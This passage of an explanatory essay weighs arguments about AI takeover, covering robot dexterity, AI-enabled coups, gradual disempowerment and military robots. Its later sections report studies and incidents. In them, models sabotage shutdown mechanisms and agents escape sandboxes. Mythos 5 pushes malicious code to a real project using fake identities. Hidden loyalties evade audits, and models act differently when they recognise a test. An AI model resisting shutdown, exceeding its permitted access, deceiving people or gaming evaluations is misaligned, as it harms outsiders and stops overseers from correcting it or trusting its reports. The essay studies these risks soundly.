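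Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks investors have badly misjudged how soon machines will be able to do manual work. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticized two makers of humanoid robots, Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach their machines by showing them videos of people working.

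AI learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write in a similar way, from huge numbers of examples, so the plan sounds reasonable. Brooks replies that in each of those cases engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, cameras record what a viewer needs, and writing preserves language for readers far away. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video of someone tying a shoelace shows where their fingers go but not how hard they pull.

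Brooks described an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

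Brooks also warned about falls. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight, and he estimates that the energy needed to move it rises at least as much, so we can't infer much about a full-sized robot's safety from a small one that seems harmless. He advises people to stay three metres from a full-sized robot while it walks. A commenter, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for an industrial robot safe enough to work outside an enclosure. Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative until they turn out not to be.

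Another reader raised a better objection. Language models mastered language from text alone, although sceptics had said a machine couldn't do so without experience of the things that words refer to. Perhaps enough video could likewise make up for missing touch. Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him too, so his confidence about hands deserves some caution. The same reader noted, however, that nobody has as much data on dexterity as there is text on the internet.

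The robots of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Clubic's *Terminator 2 a 35 ans et ressort au cinéma* (2026) reports that humanoids ran the 100 metres in record time at games in Beijing, though many finished in a crash mat and some caught fire. Two dancing robots at a Paris trade fair smashed two screens they hadn't detected. Clubic also says that most humanoids still struggle with a slightly heavy door. However, Le Fil Robotique's *Les robots d'inspection industrielle peuvent désormais ouvrir des portes et s'authentifier automatiquement* (2026) describes inspection robots from the Swiss company ANYbotics that can get through doors. The company's partners make access systems and digital credentials, which suggests that its robots get in by identifying themselves rather than by operating the handle.

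Robots have also improved at finer work. Ben-Gurion University's *Could AI Robots Take Over the World?* reports that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can fetch objects and hand them to people. Punto Informatico's *I robot umanoidi fanno kung fu, ma non sanno aprire una porta* says that Figure's latest model, Figure 03, handles objects delicately but exasperatingly slowly. A robot that can't feel how hard it is pressing has to check each step by sight, and moving slowly gives it time to correct mistakes. Le Sauvage (2026), a French magazine, says that humanoids can now peel a boiled egg, but that many of the roughly fifty models at a Las Vegas trade show in January were still unusable outside demonstrations. None of these press accounts says how often a robot fails over a full day's work. They show that robots can do some delicate tasks, but they don't settle Brooks's forecast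 about profitable use.

Even if Brooks is right, machines might not need human hands to gain power. He expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups, each suited to a particular job. Clubic reports that in April the Ukrainian army won a victory using four-legged robots and aerial drones, with no soldiers on the ground. People commanded that operation, and many of Ukraine's ground robots still have remote drivers, but the operation didn't require the dexterity to light a match. Poor dexterity is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon run an economy without people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines could ever overpower us.

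Some roboticists give reasons other than robots' clumsiness. Amir Shapiro, who heads the laboratory testing the G1 at Ben-Gurion University, accepts that robots could in theory take over the world, but says the risks are manageable as long as humans remain in control. That is hard to dispute, since a takeover means losing that control. In *Terminator II avait-il raison ?*, published in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, two of the centre's roboticists respond to the film's vision of robotics. According to Clubic, they say that the development of robots is neither neutral nor inevitable but follows from political and economic choices, and they want research on humanoids to continue with clear safeguards. If they are right, people could use those choices and safeguards to prevent a takeover, though they might not do so.

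### Power, parts and repair

In the exchange with Russell, LeCun also argued that even the most intelligent machine imaginable would have some kind of body, with needs that leave it open to attack. He said a virus can kill you even though it is far less intelligent than you are. AI software runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and robots need batteries, spare parts and mechanics. People still do much of the work of providing these. According to Clubic, the CNRS roboticists point out that no robot can yet repair itself as the human body does after an injury. A machine that exterminated humanity today would therefore lose the people who maintain it, and would probably stop working soon afterwards.

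This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future. Robots are becoming less dependent on humans in some ways, and Le Sauvage reports that humanoids can now recharge or change their own batteries. But changing a battery is much easier than mining the lithium and building the battery factory. Skynet had automated factories that built its machines, and the argument would lose most of its force if robots could build and run such factories themselves.

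The argument that robots would need people does much less to rule out subjugation, because robots could need people without obeying them. The lords who exacted *robota* from their serfs depended on them for food and still ruled them. A machine that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them free.

Once hospitals, banks and food suppliers rely on AI systems for their daily work, cutting the power harms the people who cut it, so they may hesitate even after they suspect that something is wrong. The need for power and parts would also give machines like those Karnofsky describes another reason to keep behaving well until robots could take over the maintenance.

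## The view that the danger is people who command robots

Zador and LeCun expect even armies of superintelligent robots to stay under human command. Even if they are right, the people who command those armies could use them against everyone else. A robot can break a strike or arrest a judge without any drive to dominate, because the person giving the orders supplies the motive. Robots could therefore come to dominate people without revolting. A small group might use obedient machines to seize a country, or governments and companies might come to need people so little that they gradually stop serving them.

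### Soldiers who can refuse

Nobody can rule a country alone. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to hold the capital, police to arrest opponents, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep doing their jobs, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

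The possibility that people will refuse orders restrains rulers even when nobody refuses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. A ruler must therefore keep many people reasonably content and guess how many of them would carry out an outrageous order.

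Obedient machines would make that guess unnecessary. Every soldier, police officer or clerk a ruler replaces is one fewer person who has to agree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, concludes that sufficiently capable AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

A head of state or a general could do this by replacing human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone. The change could look innocent. An army might buy robots to spare its soldiers' lives and program them to follow the chain of command, as it expects soldiers to do. But human officers also know the law, and some would refuse to fire on their own parliament even if it meant a court martial. Unless designers program the robots to refuse illegal orders, the robots will obey them as readily as legal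 ones.

The head of an AI company commands no troops, but could make the company's systems secretly loyal to him or her. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots that pass their security tests, enter service and later carry out a coup. Tests might not reveal the loyalty, much as the coin-collecting agent's training score didn't reveal its mistake, because the robots would behave well in every situation the testers had created. A conspirator wouldn't need to control all the robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Because AI now does a growing share of AI research, secretly loyal systems could also pass their loyalty on to their successors.

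A small group could also gain power by keeping the most capable AI to itself. The hundreds of millions of AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario could just as well work for whoever controls the computers. They could look for flaws in military software, design weapons, plan strategy and write propaganda, while everyone else had only weaker systems. The danger depends on the size of the group's lead. If the public and rival companies have AI that is nearly as good, they may find the same flaws and repair them first.

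*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies forbid such uses and enforce the ban, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several parties. It also advises governments to buy the AI for critical systems from independent suppliers, so that a conspirator would have to corrupt more than one. These precautions are sensible, but some of the people who would have to adopt them are also the best placed to carry out a coup. It would be easier to agree on the rules now, while nobody knows who will be able to break them.

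Automation could also make coups harder. Human armies have overthrown many elected governments, and robots that refused every unconstitutional order would serve a democracy better than officers willing to seize power. The risk depends on whom the robots obey and which orders they refuse, and designers have to settle both before the robots enter service.

### When a country stops needing its people

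Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that requires no plot. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But much of the protection comes from the systems' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

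In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% of output is consumer spending. A café can sell coffee because its customers earn money by doing useful work elsewhere. If AI did that work more cheaply, most of the money now spent on wages would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A company director who regretted this could not easily opt out, because once AI makes better and faster decisions about suppliers and investments, a company that insists on human approval for each one will lose business to companies that don't.

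Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway has grown rich on oil and is still democratic. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. A state that had automated those jobs too would have less reason to respond to its citizens' demands.

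Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have survived partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce.

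People might not feel poorer while this was happening. They could live well on investments or a state income, in a growing economy, and still lose their say in what the economy was for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the necessities of life, and they think this could plausibly end in human extinction. That last step is the hardest to accept, because people with votes, property or weapons would have every reason to use them before they starved. The argument holds only if all three have become useless by then.

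Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it happening, because each remedy relies on some other system that is under the same pressure. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can buy coffee again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the tax low, as tobacco companies used their money to influence law and public attitudes.

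This answer shows how a remedy could fail, but not that it must. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, despite opposition from a rich industry. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. But their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers make sure that they do, and most of those people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The dispute is over whether votes would still count once machines did those jobs, which the example of today's pensioners can't settle.

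*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios on different grounds. They all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence, which may be too simple. Unemployment or unrest on the scale they describe could scare off investors, or bring to power a government that restricts AI, well before people lost the ability to elect one.

The slow route would also make a coup easier. In a country that runs on human labour, a conspirator has to worry about a general strike as well as soldiers. If machines already did most of the work, a strike would achieve very little.

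### Armed machines in late 2026

No government can do without human soldiers yet, but Ukraine has probably gone furthest in replacing them with machines. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On the ground, Ukrainian robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The great majority were supply runs, because aerial drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Other robots evacuated the wounded, laid mines or attacked.

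An all-robot assault can also fail. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack, but expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine says it has hit more than 4,000 of them this year. But the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count since 2022 is only 3,213, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026), so these wartime figures deserve some caution.

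The risk of a coup depends less on the number of robots than on how many people must cooperate to use them. A remotely driven robot still has a driver who can refuse, though from further behind the front. Machines that choose their own targets would remove the driver. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few instances, but not widely. So armies use robots for a good deal of carrying and dangerous work, but much less for decisions to kill.

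Humanoid robots, the machines that most resemble the Terminator, have made the least progress as weapons. Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up with Eric Trump among its investors, makes a humanoid called Phantom. It sent two to Ukraine this year, and РБК-Україна's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* says that they were tested on reconnaissance and supply work, not fighting. The tests showed that robots in the field need tougher joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. In Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, he says that around ten have been deployed so far.

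The company still has large plans. It told the Financial Times that it was in talks to supply Israel's military with up to 1,000 Phantoms for use in Gaza's tunnels, though IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* says nobody has announced a purchase. Pathak expects to begin testing armed versions as early as 2027. The company says a human should keep the final decision to use force. РБК-Україна also reports that the company ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late, so its forecasts may be less reliable evidence of what it can do than the ten robots it has.

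Pathak thinks the comparison with *The Terminator* is mistaken. In an interview that Antena 3 quotes in Romanian, he guaranteed that an AI trying to destroy humanity would use drones or nuclear arsenals, not send 100,000 humanoids. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports his reasoning that a bomb causes mass destruction more cheaply, and that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, such as sparing buildings and civilians.

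Pathak has a product to sell, but he is probably right about extermination. Even the fictional Skynet did most of its killing with missiles. His argument is much less comforting about subjugation, because a ruler can't govern a city by destroying it. Someone has to search flats, guard the television station and arrest particular people while leaving their neighbours alone. Humanoids' precision makes them a poor choice for extermination, but it would make them useful for controlling a population if they ever become reliable and cheap enough. In a BBC feature that Hiru News reposted, Pathak envisions a ground force of hundreds of thousands of AI-driven humanoids. He means it to deter foreign enemies, but such a force could also patrol its own country's streets.

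The United States is reorganising its armed forces around autonomous machines. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply robotic systems across the military. The Army ordered the creation of its own command a day later. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the order prioritises autonomous systems for use by fiscal year 2028, including artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing systems. The order also adds drone and robotics specialists to every suitable unit, so the Army evidently expects its robots to need people.

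The Pentagon's target date for the joint command is 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander and Congress may have to legislate for the budget powers Hegseth wants. Lawmakers could use those occasions to ask which orders the machines will refuse. The Army also plans to put one office in charge of buying its most important autonomous systems. That office could insist on several suppliers and on safeguards against illegal orders, or it could become the only office a conspirator needs to control.

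### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

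Most countries wanted more than this. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 had asked for binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In a General Assembly committee three weeks earlier, 163 countries had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*, only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

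Some observers want countries to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way, and most countries joined it, though the United States and Russia did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still make such weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the armies buying the most of them.

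Even a strong treaty would address the danger of a coup only indirectly. If it required a person to judge each strike, an army would need many operators, some of whom could refuse an illegal order. But a dictator who personally commanded every robot might satisfy a treaty that only required the weapons to stay under human control. The convention also applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar unrest, so its rules wouldn't necessarily cover robots that a government sent against demonstrators.

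### Does this view compete with the fear of a machine takeover?

The two fears can call for opposite designs. Someone who worries mainly about misaligned machines wants robots that accept correction and never override the people in charge, while someone who worries about coups wants robots that will sometimes disobey the people in charge. A robot that refused to fire on a crowd but let technicians switch it off would partly satisfy both. The ruler could then have it retrained, but that would take time and the help of technicians, who might also refuse.

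They can also conflict over who should build AI. Soares fears that competition will push some developer into releasing an unsafe system, which is a reason to have few developers and watch them closely. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns against letting a few people control the best systems. Outside auditors with real access to a small number of companies might reduce both risks, provided the auditors didn't all answer to the same government.

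In other respects the dangers add to each other. An army that obeys one person will also obey any hacker or misaligned AI that can issue orders in that person's name. The officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament would have been just as much of an obstacle to a machine sending orders in the plotters' names. A ruler who replaces such officers removes a protection against both himself and machines.

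The leader of a coup would also struggle to supervise the AI that carried it out. He would have to trust it with weapons and plans, and he couldn't ask many people to check its work, because most of them would object to the coup. An AI with a hidden loyalty to him that auditors had missed would look much like one with an unintended aim that they had missed, so he might discover too late that the AI wasn't loyal to him.

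This makes it difficult to add up the risks. If an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would be fairly good evidence that its makers had succeeded in aligning it with someone. A successful human coup is therefore partly an alternative to a machine takeover. But an attempted coup could turn into a machine takeover halfway through, so adding separate estimates of the two probabilities would count some disasters twice.

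## Would machines seek control? What tests and incidents show

Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, existed only as a calculation. Palisade Research, an American group, has since tried something similar with a real machine. Its *Technical Report* describes how the group put a language model in control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. A big red button in the room was marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would turn the robot off at its next action.

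When the model saw a person press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to tell whether resistance was really less common with the physical dog, since a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60% could easily produce 3 in 10. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance rarer but didn't end it in the simulation.

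Palisade's researchers also ran shutdown tests without a robot, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even after an explicit instruction not to interfere. Results varied greatly between models and with small changes in wording. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. A robot's maker would probably put a rule about off switches there.

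### Survival, the task or muddled orders?

A model might resist shutdown because training has given it a general tendency to keep itself running. It might resist only because it can't finish its current task once it is off. Or its instructions might conflict, with no clear priority between them.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations with a version of Palisade's test. A model requests maths problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. At the third problem, a message warns that requesting another will shut the machine down. To obey, the model must request it anyway and lose the chance to submit any answers.

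Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The researchers counted every other action as disobedience, including attempts to save its work or hand in the answers early, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Immediate obedience rose to 84% when the instructions warned Gemini in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. It rose to 100% when they also said that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else.

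When the researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, it still obeyed in all 1,000 runs. In a separate test, they restored the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after Gemini had handed in its answers, and again it always obeyed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also obeyed every time in these tests, over 500 runs each.

The test with the finished task is the most informative, because a model with a strong general tendency to preserve itself should resist even when it has no work left. None of the three models did. Google DeepMind concludes that the original resistance came from ambiguous instructions. It treats this as a risk of accidents, in which nobody intends the harm, rather than as good evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

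That conclusion is reasonable, but even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures among a million agents. Google DeepMind also accepts that resistance could return if the test were modified. Palisade's clarified instructions had worked less well, including when Google DeepMind tried them, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. But Google DeepMind tested three models and Palisade tested thirteen, so a fix that works for Gemini may not work for Grok.

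Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when it told them they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*. This could reflect a fear of death, but it also fits the task explanation, because a model that will never run again can't come back later to finish its task. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, whose article Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* presents in Romanian, considers it an open question why some resistance persists. He compares a model that alters a shutdown program with a rabbit that runs from a fox. Both actions help something to continue, but only the rabbit has to rebuild its own body constantly to stay alive.

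A further result fits neither explanation well. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. The chatbots' own survival wasn't at stake, and deleting the other model was the task. Imitation may be part of the explanation, since the human writing in their training data is full of people protecting their companions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. But a robot that resists shutdown is still hard to switch off, even if it is only imitating such stories.

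One reader commented on Google DeepMind's post that it had missed the point. The reader argued that Gemini had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it finishing its task, which is exactly the reasoning behind instrumental goals. Gemini obeyed the clearer instructions, in the reader's view, only because it currently gives instructions more weight, and developers can't write a rule against every harmful step that a more capable model might find useful. A member of the research team replied that a narrow version of this reasoning, tied to one task, was enough to explain the results, which gave no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader answered that no separate general tendency was necessary, because a model that reasons more will conclude that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

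The reader seems right that the narrow version is enough for the argument about instrumental goals, but the danger depends on how long the task lasts. A model working through a few maths problems has a reason to stay switched on for minutes, while the agent told to maximise a shipping company's profits would have one for ten years.

### The July 2026 incident

All these models were in artificial situations. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't immediately obey the original shutdown message, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced some in July 2026.

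In a cybersecurity challenge, UK AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs.

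In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

The conditions made misbehaviour easier. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and it had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking its limits. The programmer Simon Willison was entirely unsurprised that agents in this position attacked real targets. But some agents attacked real targets even when they had the instructions they needed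 to solve the challenge as intended, and a person hired to do a job doesn't normally need to be told not to break into other people's property.

AISI attributes what the agents did to persistence at the task. They weren't seeking power, and they didn't try to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. But they did use deception and false identities to pursue a goal that had nothing to do with either. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies of a model would coordinate, and these agents did so a little without being asked, although they were all working on the same puzzle.

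Several other companies disclosed incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly treated the incidents as alike. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by mistake. But in his view, nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

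It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from training and testing. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up then connected it. Four in 481 million is a misleading estimate of how common the behaviour is, because most of those records offered no comparable opportunity. AISI's 10 in 122 would be just as misleading as an estimate for ordinary use, because it comes from a hard task with the safeguards off.

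### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the attack with simulated responses so that the model's actions could not affect real people.

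An agent on a long job can't keep all its earlier work in view, so it relies on a summary. Just before Mythos 5 was due to submit the malicious code, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue after all 16, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs.

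A section in the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better, as direct orders had in the shutdown tests, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It should not have needed the order, since it could say when asked that the attack would hurt someone. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the answers of three models, including Mythos 5, clearly did not match their actions.

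Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, although real programmers commonly use them too. It sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although that was the actual year. All 15 supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training has favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them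 finish a task, but their evidence for that cause is indirect.

This differs from the danger in most takeover stories, where a machine knows what it is doing and hides it. People often supervise AI agents by reading their reasoning, and a supervisor who reads that the target is imaginary may see nothing wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automatic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the attack in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The company also accepts that the underlying failures may not be specific to cybersecurity.

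AISI's researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges to find out whether the attack was a fluke. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what usually prevented an attempt in the other cases.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
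| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom of the table, both have attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it could not, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might well attack. OpenAI's next two models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack more often, although they may differ from GPT-5.5 in more than ability. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell sharply in later models. If those later models really are better behaved, greater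 ability doesn't have to bring more misconduct.

### Why a good score may mislead

Another set of tests shows a similar improvement. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which appeared in November.

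If training has taught Mythos 5.2 to accept failure rather than break its limits, that is very good news, because it weakens the link between having a task and seeking whatever power would help complete it. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any earlier Claude model tested recently to voice suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. If a model can recognise a test, behaving well in it doesn't show that the model would behave well elsewhere.

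If Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a related figure from a different set of Anthropic's tests. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. If the same share held in the sandbox and the model behaved perfectly in all of those cases, its rate in the rest would be 5.4%, still far below 39%.

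So the improvement may well be real, but this calculation borrows a number from other tests and assumes that awareness always improves behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' better conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs on their 100 challenges, but much more often in the later Anthropic models' runs.

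Suspicion that a situation is staged can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model thinks it is being graded on its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks its surroundings are imaginary, it may see no reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It was right, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling him simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

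Since the incidents, Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It published the new rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 in September and gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. In a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the writer accepts that today's models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the writer is unsure that current methods would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year from now, when such a model might be more dangerous and better at avoiding detection.

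### How good is the evidence overall?

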